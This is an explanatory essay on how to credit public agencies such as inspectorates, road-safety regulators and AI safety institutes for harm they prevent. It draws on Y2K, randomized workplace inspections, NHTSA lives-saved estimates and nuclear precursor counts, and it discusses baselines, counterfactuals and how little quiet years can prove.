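# How to credit public agencies for harm they prevent, with AI safety institutes as the case

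## Why prevented harm is hard to see and hard to credit

Workplace inspectors, flood engineers and the government institutes that test advanced AI systems all work to prevent harm, and their best result is an uneventful year. To credit such an agency, someone has to work out how much harm would have occurred without it, and then how much of the difference is due to the agency rather than to others working on the same danger. Both steps are difficult. The repair of the world's computers before 1 January 2000 illustrates this, because people still argue about whether it was needed.

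### The Year 2000 repairs

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so that 1998 became 98. Computers using this convention could mistake 2000 for 1900 and then make errors in anything that involved comparing dates, such as whether a card had expired, how old a patient was, or how much interest a customer owed. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s finding and repairing the fault. *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) puts American spending at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the evidence behind them is thin.

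When January 1, 2000 arrived, very little broke, and the view spread that the Year 2000 computer problem had been a hoax. Winter's *Separating Hype from Reality* quotes John Koskinen, who ran the White House's Year 2000 effort, as saying that the only way to be a hero would have been "for half the world to stop" and for someone then to restart it.

The Year 2000 fault was real. Thomas recounts that in mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, and the computers shut the reactor down. About one in ten Visa card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Some faults were not fixed in time, and they suggest what the others might have done. In Britain, a pathology system in nine hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Thomas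 led Deloitte's international Year 2000 consulting services for several years, so he has an interest in whether the problem is seen as real, but the reactor's shutdown in the test does not depend on his opinion.

The case against the Y2K repairs rests on places that did less. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, which repaired only critical systems. Its official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999. Italy suffered no more from computer failures than Australia, which had spent an estimated A$12 billion. Small firms and schools that had repaired nothing also reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin, an economist who had said before 2000 that the danger was overstated, concludes that most organisations could have fixed systems as they failed and made advance repairs only to the few that must never stop.

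Italy is a less clean comparison than it looks. Figures that Thomas reproduces put Italian spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States, so Italy was still doing perhaps half as much that year. Latecomers also paid less for repairs. Mending a line of business code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but only a few pennies later, as automated tools improved, and the countries that started early had paid for those tools. Quiggin replies that the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, is hard to reconcile with a country solving the problem by relying on other countries' work. He also asks why Australia should not have done the same if that was enough for Italy.

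One part of the danger seems to have been much smaller than people feared, for reasons unrelated to repairs. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment) to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 cut the forecast to 0.001%. The Senate committee still judged the spending necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made inaction look too risky. The decision may well have been sensible at the time, but that does not show how much harm the repairs prevented.

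The Y2K repairs probably prevented many failures, mostly in billing and payroll, and a smaller number of serious ones. Nobody can say whether that was worth $100 billion, and governments made little effort to find out. Quiggin notes that Australia accounted for its programme with a 17-page report and a press release, and made no attempt to compare costs and benefits.

### Three separate difficulties

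Averted harm is hard to see partly because it leaves no record. A hospital that repaired its software in 1998 has no list of the patients it would otherwise have misdiagnosed. Even the failures that did happen were poorly recorded, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, while reliable news services were reporting incidents in many of them. Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, warned Congress that the government had probably not heard about every error at American firms, because it could not compel them to report.

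Even with a perfect record of January 2000, an evaluator could not tell what the Y2K repairs achieved without comparing it with a January in which nobody had repaired anything. That comparison is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the agency (here, the whole repair effort) had not acted. Nobody can observe it, so the best an evaluator can do is find a stand-in, as Quiggin did with Italy, and consider how far it differs from the real thing. Prevention often makes stand-ins less reliable because its benefits spread to the places used for comparison. Multinational companies repaired their systems in countries whose governments were doing little, and suppliers who corrected a product for one customer had corrected it for the rest.

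Even if someone had established that the repairs prevented exactly 10,000 serious failures, it would still be unclear how many to credit to Koskinen's council in the White House. The Senate committee wrote that "many thousands of people" deserved credit, and named a senator, a congressman, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the chairman of the securities regulator and Koskinen's council. It then spent several pages on its own contribution, which included 35 hearings and hundreds of letters. It argued that the letters had helped move responsibility in private companies from technicians to top management, a shift it called a crucial factor in the success.

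Contribution means that the agency was one of the causes of a result, while attribution means stating how much of the result is due to it. The committee has a decent case for contribution, because letters from Congress do get the attention of chief executives. But it offered nothing to support a figure for its share, and different ways of dividing a joint result can give the same agency very different shares.

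### The preparedness paradox

People tend to judge how large a danger was by how much damage it did. This works well enough for most dangers, but it fails when someone has acted effectively to prevent harm. Successful prevention makes the danger look smaller than it was, so the prevention looks unnecessary. This is known as the preparedness paradox.

The Y2K computer fault would have led to a quiet 1 January 2000 if it was trivial, but also if it was grave and engineers had repaired it in time. The quiet alone cannot show which was true, so people who concluded from it that the danger was a hoax were claiming to know more than they did.

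Agencies are less keen to notice that an uneventful outcome also cannot show that the preparation worked. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview from that January, Koskinen treated the smooth date change as a sign that the repairs had worked, rather than that the problem had never been serious. Quiggin saw that this reasoning was convenient for anyone who had recommended the spending, because they could credit the repairs if nothing failed, while those who had advised waiting would take the blame if systems did fail. An agency that answers every doubt with the preparedness paradox is making a claim that no outcome could refute. It needs other evidence, such as the Swedish reactor test, which recorded how an unrepaired system behaved.

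The preparedness paradox is easily confused with the "prevention paradox", a term from epidemiology. That term originally referred to Geoffrey Rose's 1981 observation that most cases of a disease come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people began to use it for the preparedness paradox as well.

### What harm-control agencies count instead

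Malcolm Sparrow, a professor of public management at Harvard, has argued for years that agencies that control harm need their own way to account for their work. Sparrow (2012) reckons that roughly half of what governments do is control harms, yet management reform over the preceding two decades had borrowed its ideas from private companies, which focus on satisfied customers and efficient processes. Those ideas don't much help an agency whose purpose is to reduce poisonings. In *Puzzles of measurement*, Sparrow (2008) states the demand on behalf of regulated businesses: "If your business is harm-control, show me harms you have controlled."

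Agencies usually report their outputs, which are the things they produce, such as inspections, tests and reports. Outcomes are the changes in the world that result. Police forces report arrests, workplace inspectors report visits and fines, and customs officers report searches and seizures. Sparrow traces this habit to the way agencies organise themselves. An office built around a function, such as enforcement, tends to produce figures on how much enforcement it did, and officials like those figures to be large and to rise every year.

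An agency can report large figures without achieving anything. If customs officers seize twice as much contraband as last year, they may have become better at searching, or smugglers may have doubled their trade. An excellent agency can also look idle in its figures. Suppose two towns each have a new gang of burglars. Police in one town notice the pattern after five break-ins and arrest the gang. Police in the other notice nothing until there have been 200 break-ins, then make many arrests and bring the next year's total down to 100. The second force can report those arrests and a 50% fall in burglary, while the first has almost nothing to report, even though its residents were far better off.

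Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, finds that many police forces still rely on a few indicators: falls in reported serious crime, the share of crimes cleared up, response times, and enforcement counts such as arrests and stop-and-frisk searches. He observes that large yearly falls in crime are possible only where crime has first grown out of control (quoted in *Governing*). A force that spots problems early therefore has no such falls to report.

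Sparrow's remedy is for agencies to organise their work around particular concentrations of harm, so that they can show what happened to each. This suits burglary, which is common and usually reported, better than it suits other harms. Most fraud, bribery and domestic violence stays out of sight, so an agency may not know the size of the problem it is trying to reduce (Sparrow 2010, *Invisible harms*). For rare disasters, there may be no concentration to track at all. Sparrow's 2012 essay says practitioners are still waiting for guidance on questions including how to justify a preventive budget year after year without a catastrophe.

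### What voters pay for

If voters give no credit for prevention, politicians have little reason to fund it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found this pattern in American disaster spending. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county, they added up federal spending in the three years before the election on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed when a county received more of each kind of spending, allowing for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

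For relief, it did. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. For preparedness, the estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. (On the logarithmic scale that Healy and Malhotra used for spending per head, the coefficients were 0.454 for relief, with a standard error of 0.133, and −0.136 for preparedness, with a standard error of 0.104.)

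The preparedness spending that voters ignored was useful. In a separate analysis, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less disaster damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single cycle, and about $15 once Healy and Malhotra added the discounted savings of later years. These are averages, and Healy and Malhotra concede that the next dollar would probably save somewhat less, since governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Despite these returns, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief.

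Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may not reward prevention because they cannot see what would have happened without it. This is one of several possible explanations they list, and they did not test it directly. They found that voters rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals. Collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, won no votes, even though that work is highly visible. So voters' preference for direct payments may explain part of the result.

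Better information might still increase support for prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises a later study in the journal *Political Behavior*, which found that people oppose preparedness spending because they are poorly informed about its advantages over relief, not because they lack first-hand experience of disasters. If that is right, an agency that can credibly explain what it prevented could win more support for its budget.

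An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes are especially hard to credit for preventing harm because the worst harms they work against are rare or have not yet happened, so there is no run of past disasters to compare with a quiet year.

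## How to state a claim of prevented harm

Nobody can check the claim "we made people safer", because no evidence would count against it. To make it testable, an agency has to say which harm it reduced, for whom, over what period, compared with what, and through whose decision. For example, an inspectorate that examines a dam above a city might claim to have protected the public. A testable version would be: "From 2027 to 2031, the chance that the dam fails and floods the 40,000 people below it is 1% a year. Without an inspectorate it would have been 2%, because the owner would not have rebuilt the spillway." Engineers can dispute both percentages, and an evaluator can look into why the owner rebuilt.

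British officials already have to supply several of these details. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant spending, says they should consider who is meant to benefit, how many people, where and by when. The government's *Magenta Book* (2026) defines an impact evaluation as an objective test of what changed, by how much, and how far the intervention caused it.

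The owner's decision belongs in the claim because inspectors prevent harm by getting somebody else, here the dam's owner, to do something they would not otherwise have done. The UK government's *Evaluation of the Office for Value for Money* makes a claim of this kind about a Treasury unit that pressed departments to find savings. It says that departments set efficiency targets backed by delivery plans and "would not have taken this approach without the intervention" of the unit. The reason it gives is that earlier targets had no such plans. The claim is about savings, not harm, but it is clear what would count against it, such as evidence that a department had begun writing its plan before the unit asked.

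### The size of a lowered risk

The usual measure of a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by the loss if it happens. An agency's effect is the difference between two such products:

risk reduction = p0 × L0 − p1 × L1

The expected harm an agency prevents each year is p₀L₀ − p₁L₁, where p is the yearly probability of the harm and L is the loss it would cause. The subscript 0 marks the baseline, the specific counterfactual used for the comparison, and 1 marks the world with the agency. If a dam's failure would cost £10 billion and an inspectorate lowers its yearly probability from 2% to 1%, the inspectorate's work is worth £200 million minus £100 million, or £100 million a year. Sirens that halved the loss but left the probability at 2% would be worth the same.

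FEMA's *The Benefit-Cost Model* (2019), a training manual from the American disaster agency, uses the same formula, subtracting yearly costs after a protective project from yearly costs before it. The figures are yearly because nobody knows when a flood will come. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The costs include losses across the whole affected community, whether or not the government would have paid for them, and the manual values a death at $6.9 million.

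Floods vary in size, so analysts estimate the loss for several sizes. The Washington Military Department's *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Flood Mitigation Projects* gives the example of replacing an undersized culvert with a bridge. Closing the road costs $124,062 a day in detours. The analyst enters the expected road damage and days of closure for 10-year, 25-year and 100-year floods, first with the culvert and then with the bridge, and the software calculates the difference.

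For floods, the probabilities can come from long records of rain and rivers. For a harm that has never happened, p0 and p1 are matters of judgement, and small changes in them can greatly change the result. If engineers agree that the dam's chance of failure is now 1%, but put the baseline anywhere from 1.2% to 4%, the inspectorate's work could be worth between £20 million and £300 million a year. The total also depends on how long the benefit lasts. If the owner's own staff would have found the fault a year later, it lasts one year instead of five.

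### Choosing the baseline

"Without the agency" can mean several things. These are invented figures for the same dam, which has a 1% yearly chance of failure with the inspectorate at work:

| Baseline | Yearly chance of failure | Credit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything, including the owner | 5% | £400 million |
| No inspectorate, but the owner and insurer still check the dam | 2% | £100 million |
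| A weaker inspectorate that can advise but not order repairs | 1.4% | £40 million |
| The same inspectorate without this one visit | 1.2% | £20 million |

The £400 million overstates what the inspectorate achieved, because the owner would have wanted to protect the dam even without an inspectorate. The UK government's Green Book calls its baseline "business as usual" and warns that this "does not mean doing nothing". People and organisations continue to pursue their own aims, and public bodies continue to spend their existing budgets. Results that would have happened anyway are "deadweight", and only the rest, the "additionality", should be credited to the intervention. Exaggerating the dangers of business as usual makes government action look better than it is. Agencies usually draft their own baselines, so outsiders should check that part of the claim most closely.

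The other three figures are all correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A minister thinking of abolishing the inspectorate needs the £100 million figure, and one who wants to take away its power to order repairs needs the £40 million figure. A manager deciding whether visits like this one are worth repeating needs the £20 million figure, which is small because the next routine visit would probably have caught the fault. An agency that reports on a single visit but uses the "no inspectorate" figure claims five times the credit it should.

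An agency also can't calculate its total credit by adding up the credit for each visit. That sum can be too low. If two inspectors would each have spotted the fault, neither visit earns credit on its own, even though cancelling both might have lost the dam. An agency can also count the same benefit twice. In FEMA's example, one project raises a house above flood level, and a later drainage project is credited with protecting the house as if it still stood at its old height. The baseline for one act has to include everything else the agency has done.

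The past works as a baseline only if the danger would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose heavier rain would have raised the dam's chance of failure from 2% to 4%, and the inspectorate held it to 3%. Comparing before and after would show a loss of £100 million a year under the inspectorate, even though it saved £100 million a year relative to the 4% chance without it. When a danger is growing quickly, a claim of prevented harm has to compare what happened with the agency to what would have happened without it.

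### Lowering a risk and averting a disaster

Without an inspectorate, the dam would survive in 98 years out of 100. If inspections halve the risk and never cause a failure themselves, then in an average century they prevent one failure, miss another, and make no difference in the other 98 years. The dam therefore survives in 99 years, but only about one of those is due to the inspections. A director may well be right to say "we halved the risk", but would almost certainly be wrong to announce in December that "we prevented a dam failure this year". The lower risk is still worth paying for, even though inspections make no difference in most years.

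Claims to have prevented actual harm make more sense when the danger arrived. Nepal began strengthening school buildings against earthquakes in 1997, and a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck in 2015. None of the 300 strengthened schools collapsed. In *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe*, Rabonza, Lin and Lallemant (2022) estimated how many lives the work had saved in 70 of these buildings in the Kathmandu Valley. For each building, they multiplied the number of people inside by the chance that the shaking would bring it down, and then by 20%, the share of occupants they assumed would die in a collapse. They did this for the buildings with and without the strengthening. The expected deaths were zero with it and 25 without it. Using a different map of the shaking, which they think is less accurate, they estimated that the work had saved 68 lives.

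But the earthquake struck on a Saturday, when the schools were nearly empty. Rabonza and colleagues say they assumed the classrooms were as full as on a school day, yet they still write in their conclusion of an estimated 25 lives saved "during the 2015 Gorkha earthquake". The number of pupils actually saved in their classrooms must have been close to zero. Nepalese schools are open for about 15% of the hours in a year, so if a similar earthquake struck at a random time, the same figures would give an average of roughly four lives saved.

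Their second calculation avoids this difficulty by estimating a lowered risk. They simulated 100,000 years of earthquakes, allowing for the hours when schools are shut. In an average year, about 13 people would die in the 5,029 school buildings in their data if none had been strengthened, and about one if all had been. The estimate of 12 lives saved a year does not depend on which day of the week an earthquake strikes, but it does depend on the same assumptions about how buildings collapse and how many occupants die.

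### What quiet years can show

Suppose the inspectorate cites five years without a failure as evidence that the yearly risk is now 1% and not 2%. If the risk is 1%, the chance of five years without a failure is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. If it is 2%, the chance is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 1.05, so the evidence barely supports the claim. Someone who began by thinking 1% and 2% equally likely should now put the odds at 51 to 49 in favor of 1%.

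The inspectorate would need about 227 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10, because (0.99/0.98)ⁿ = 10 when n is about 227. The danger would have to stay the same throughout, and a ratio of 10 is respectable but far from proof. A single disaster would also leave plenty of doubt. A disaster is twice as likely in any year if the risk is 2% than if it is 1%, so it would cancel the evidence from about 68 quiet years.

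Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they use a rule the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, surgeons can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. By this rule, showing that the dam's yearly risk is no more than 1% would take 300 quiet years. Five years are too few for the rule, but the exact calculation puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at 45%.

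If a record is short, an estimate that combines it with what people believed beforehand will depend almost entirely on that prior belief. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that even starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates when there have been no events. After five quiet years, for example, starting from the assumption that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely leads to an estimate of 14% a year. Another standard neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, leads to 8%. Both would seem too high to a dam engineer who knew the structure was sound. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the information people actually have and being candid about it. The inspectorate therefore has to base its case for 1% on what engineers know about spillways rather than on the number of quiet years.

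An agency that oversees thousands of similar sites can support a claim of prevented harm much more easily, because it sees enough failures to compare groups of sites directly, sometimes in controlled studies.

### Moving the claim to an earlier step

Better detection can improve the count of a hidden harm such as smuggling, but it helps little with events that Whitley, in *Five Methods for Measuring Unobserved Events*, calls "infrequent", such as terrorist attacks. An agency trying to prevent such events has to look for evidence earlier in the chain of events that leads to them.

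*Performance Measurement Challenges and Strategies* (2003), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, advises programmes that try to prevent disasters to measure earlier signs of danger and to show, for instance by modelling, how these are tied to the disaster. If the only goal is "no disaster", a programme meets it every year until a disaster happens, however much it spends and however many close calls it has. The paper's example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors. There had been no reactor accidents since at least 1999, so the NRC also set yearly goals for "precursors", events that bring a reactor closer to an accident.

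The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program ranks these events by how likely each was to damage the reactor's core. In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) puts the chance of core damage in that event at four in a million. It counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, which give the NRC events to study from a decade without accidents.

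The most useful early step for crediting an agency is one that someone else chose to take, such as a company repairing a flaw or delaying a release, or a ministry changing a rule. These steps leave dated records, and an evaluator can question the people who took them. AI safety institutes, too, will have to rest most of their claims on such steps. The dam inspectorate's claim would become: "The owner rebuilt the spillway in 2026 because of our report, and would otherwise have waited until at least 2031." Minutes showing that the owner had hired the builders before the inspector arrived would refute this claim.

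This makes the claim much easier to test, but it no longer includes an amount of harm. Expressing the harm in lives or pounds requires an estimate of how likely the old spillway was to bring down the dam, which brings back the uncertainty. Some repairs prevent no harm, either because the fault would never have caused any or because the danger moves elsewhere, as when a new lock sends a burglar to the house next door.

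Steps also differ greatly in importance. Two of the 74 nuclear precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk from all of them, so the count could easily fall from one decade to the next while the danger rose. An agency that counts repaired flaws has the same problem if one of them could have killed thousands and the other fifty were trivial.

A claim to have prevented an earlier step toward a disaster needs a baseline, just as a claim to have prevented the disaster does. Hunter found no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors and takes this as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective. But the trend would look the same if plant owners were keeping their reactors safe for their own reasons. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what owners would do with less oversight, which a count of precursors doesn't show.

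Finally, a claim based on documented repairs misses what the agency achieves by existing. Some owners mend their dams before an inspection because they know it is coming. The inspector then has no repair to report, even though the owner might have let the dam decay if no inspection had been due.

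## Measuring prevention when harms are frequent enough to count

Workplace injuries are common enough that researchers have been able to test inspections almost as they would test a drug, by comparing injuries at inspected and uninspected workplaces. Dams fail too rarely for a similar test, even one comparing a thousand inspected dams with a thousand uninspected ones.

Measuring the effect of workplace inspections requires something like a drug trial because the obvious comparisons mislead. Levine (2012) explained the difficulty to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to be the dangerous ones, and comparing them with uninspected workplaces makes inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit makes inspections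 look too effective, because injury rates usually drop back after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes.

Employers' injury logs are also a poor guide, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller records. In the late 1980s the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. After the fines, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

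### Inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Because the selection was random, the workplaces that weren't chosen show roughly what would have happened to the others without an inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. All had a single site and at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with the eligible firm closest in size in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection gives firms no new reason to file those.

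Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. (The paper gives these as −0.177 to −0.021 and −0.513 to −0.083, which appear to be logarithms because their midpoints convert to 9.4% and 26%.) The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or closed firms. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had disappeared, against 5.6% of the others.

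Levine slightly overstated the evidence when he told Congress that the study was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard". A Department of Labor review rated the evidence "moderate" because the researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms to inspect. They instead built their comparison group from uninspected firms in general, which may have included some that Cal/OSHA drew but its inspectors skipped. The reviewers were still fairly confident in the result because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

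Later work makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal OSHA programme that also allocated some inspections at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where a visit would help most.

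These experiments measure the effect of one visit, not of having an inspectorate, because the uninspected firms still had to obey the law and knew that an inspector might come. Levine acknowledges that the method does not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces.

Scaling the result up to a national total is also risky. Levine valued one inspection at roughly $230,000 over five years. He applied that to nearly all of the 97,000 inspections that state and federal agencies carry out each year and got a "very rough" $22 billion. But about half of those inspections follow complaints or accidents, and he reached the $230,000 by assuming that every cost of injury falls by 26%. Using the 9.4% fall in the number of injuries instead would lower the total to about $8 billion.

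Voluntary schemes are especially hard to judge without random assignment. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but firms must have a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Levine imagines 100 average firms adopting a safety method that does nothing. Some happen to have few injuries for a couple of years, and only those firms qualify. The members' records then show injuries falling after they adopted the method.

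A study needs more harms to detect a smaller effect. Suppose an agency protects one of two equal groups, and harms occur independently. The study then needs about 1,500 harms in the unprotected group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. If the agency halves the risk, about 50 are enough. Real studies usually need more, because harms cluster in the worst-affected places.

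### Calculating the missing deaths

When a protection covers everyone, there is no unprotected group to compare them with. All new American cars have seat belts and air bags, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the rules for them, calculates how many more people would have died without these features.

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, starts from the people who did die. NHTSA has published 82 evaluations of individual features and rules since 1975, typically comparing vehicles built just before a feature arrived with those built just after. Each evaluation estimates the feature's effectiveness, *e*, which is the share of deaths it prevents in a given kind of crash. If *D* people died in cars that had the feature, *D*/(1 − *e*) would have died without it. Kahane gives the example of 381 belted drivers killed in frontal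 collisions in cars of the 1999 model year, and takes the features away one at a time, newest first:

| Feature removed | Effectiveness | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal air bags | 25.3% | 381 | 510 | 129 |
| Three-point seat belts | 42% | 510 | 879 | 369 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 1,000 | 121 |

So 381 recorded deaths imply another 619 drivers who would have died in a 1960 car. Removing the features in a different order would give the same total but could divide it differently among them. Kahane repeats this calculation for all the fatal crashes on record, extends the model back to the years before those records began, and estimates that safety features saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. In 2012, 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks, and about 49,200 would have died without the features.

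This method is much better than a before-and-after comparison. Deaths per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, but Kahane attributes a fall of 56% to vehicle features. Everything else, including better roads, better medicine and fewer young drivers, accounts for a separate fall of 57%. (Together the two falls leave 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19%, of the 1960 rate.) The method can also show when a rule had no detectable effect. NHTSA's evaluators found that the roof-strength rule saved lives in cars but found no such effect in light trucks.

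Still, these are lives saved by belts and air bags, and NHTSA is only one of the reasons cars have them and people use them. Lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mostly because states passed laws requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars. Manufacturers also fitted some features before any rule required them.

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, try to separate the effects of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) from what manufacturers would have done anyway. For each rule, they count as voluntary the share of new vehicles that already complied in the last model year before NHTSA proposed it, and they hold that share fixed for every later year. If 30% of new cars complied before the proposal and all new cars complied two years afterwards, the rule gets credit for 70% of new cars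 from then on.

The other inputs are the price of each feature, the extra fuel its weight consumes, and the value of the deaths, injuries and damage it prevents. From 1968 to 2019, the benefits came to $17.3 trillion and the costs to just over $1 trillion. Simons and colleagues credit the rules with $10.9 trillion of the benefits, or 63%. In 2019 the benefits were 23 times the costs. That ratio includes a value for lost quality of life. The ratio was 5 to 1 for economic losses alone, such as medical bills and lost work.

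The assumption that the voluntary share stays fixed has the largest effect on NHTSA's credit. If manufacturers would have increased the share of cars with a feature from 30% to 60% without a rule, NHTSA should get credit for 40% of cars instead of 70%. Some growth seems likely, since safety features become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience making them. The method could also give NHTSA too little credit, because it counts features fitted before NHTSA proposed a rule as voluntary, and some manufacturers may have fitted them because they expected one.

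The 23-to-1 ratio of benefits to costs does not reflect this uncertainty. If a car would have had the feature anyway, both the cost and the benefit of that feature drop out of NHTSA's totals. Excluding such cars could therefore leave the ratio about the same while reducing NHTSA's credit by trillions of dollars.

Much of the harm that natural disaster projects prevent lies in the future, so evaluators have to forecast it. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) covers 23 years of federal grants for work such as buying out flood-prone houses and adding hurricane shutters. It estimates how much each kind of project would reduce future losses, assuming that buildings last 75 years. The projects cost $27.4 billion and had estimated benefits of $157.9 billion, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The estimates are based on a sample of projects, and Pew Charitable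 Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019) cautions that the samples are small in some states.

The value of a benefit spread over 75 years depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future gains. NIBS used 2.2%, at which $1 a year for 75 years is worth about $37 today. At 7%, the White House budget office's rate at the time, the same stream is worth about $14. If all the benefits shrank in that proportion, the benefit-cost ratio would be little more than 2 to 1. The projects would still be worth doing, and NIBS also found them cost-effective at higher rates.

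Preventing deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress accounts for 43% of the benefits in NIBS's *Mitigation Saves* (2019). NIBS's *Mitigation Saves* (2020) puts the share at 89% for grants against wind damage, so the result for those grants depends heavily on how many people will be able to reach a shelter in a storm.

People also apply these ratios too broadly. An earlier NIBS study, from 2005, found that FEMA's grants saved $4 for every $1 spent, and people then used that figure to justify every kind of disaster mitigation. Even when applied only to the grants, a ratio of 6 to 1 measures the return on projects such as shutters and buyouts. How much of that benefit to credit to the federal government depends on what states and owners would have paid for without the grants.

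### Near misses and minor incidents

Some disasters are too rare for any of these methods, so agencies count smaller events instead, as the NRC does with its reactor precursors. Suppose a plant has 200 near misses a year, and on average one in 1,000 turns into a disaster. Halving the near misses would cut the expected number of disasters from 0.2 a year to 0.1 if the ones prevented were typical, but only to 0.19 if they were the 100 mildest, each with a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster.

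Small and large accidents can have different causes. A chemical plant can prevent most of its sprains and falls with better flooring and lifting equipment while its pressure valves corrode. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, written by a University of Pennsylvania researcher for the Center for Progressive Reform, says that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that fully comply with the rules and misses firms with low injury rates whose workers face dangers that have not yet caused serious harm.

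Near misses can substitute for disasters in measuring prevention if they are events that could lead to one, such as a reactor losing outside power, rather than unrelated accidents, such as a worker tripping in the car park. To weight these events by their danger, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, engineers must already understand how the disaster would unfold, which is much harder for a new technology.

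Near misses are also recorded only if somebody reports them. If an agency persuades operators to be more candid, its count of near misses may rise even as the danger falls, just as employers sometimes log more injuries after an inspection.

### Whether AI harms meet the conditions

For most AI harms, nobody knows how much use produced them. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that reported harms could double because AI systems are failing more often, because people are detecting or reporting more of the failures, or because people are using AI twice as much. If reports rise from 100 to 200 while use grows from 10 million tasks to 40 million, the number of reports per task has halved.

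Unlike most AI harms, self-driving car crashes can be measured as a rate. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and the miles driven are known, so anyone can compare crashes per million miles between companies and over time. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) have no such denominator, because no one records how many are made. Nearly all large American employers use software to track job applicants, but they don't have to disclose when AI helped to reject one. In hospitals, the rate depends on whether an evaluator divides by the number of AI outputs, decisions in which a clinician responded to one, or patient visits during which the system was running.

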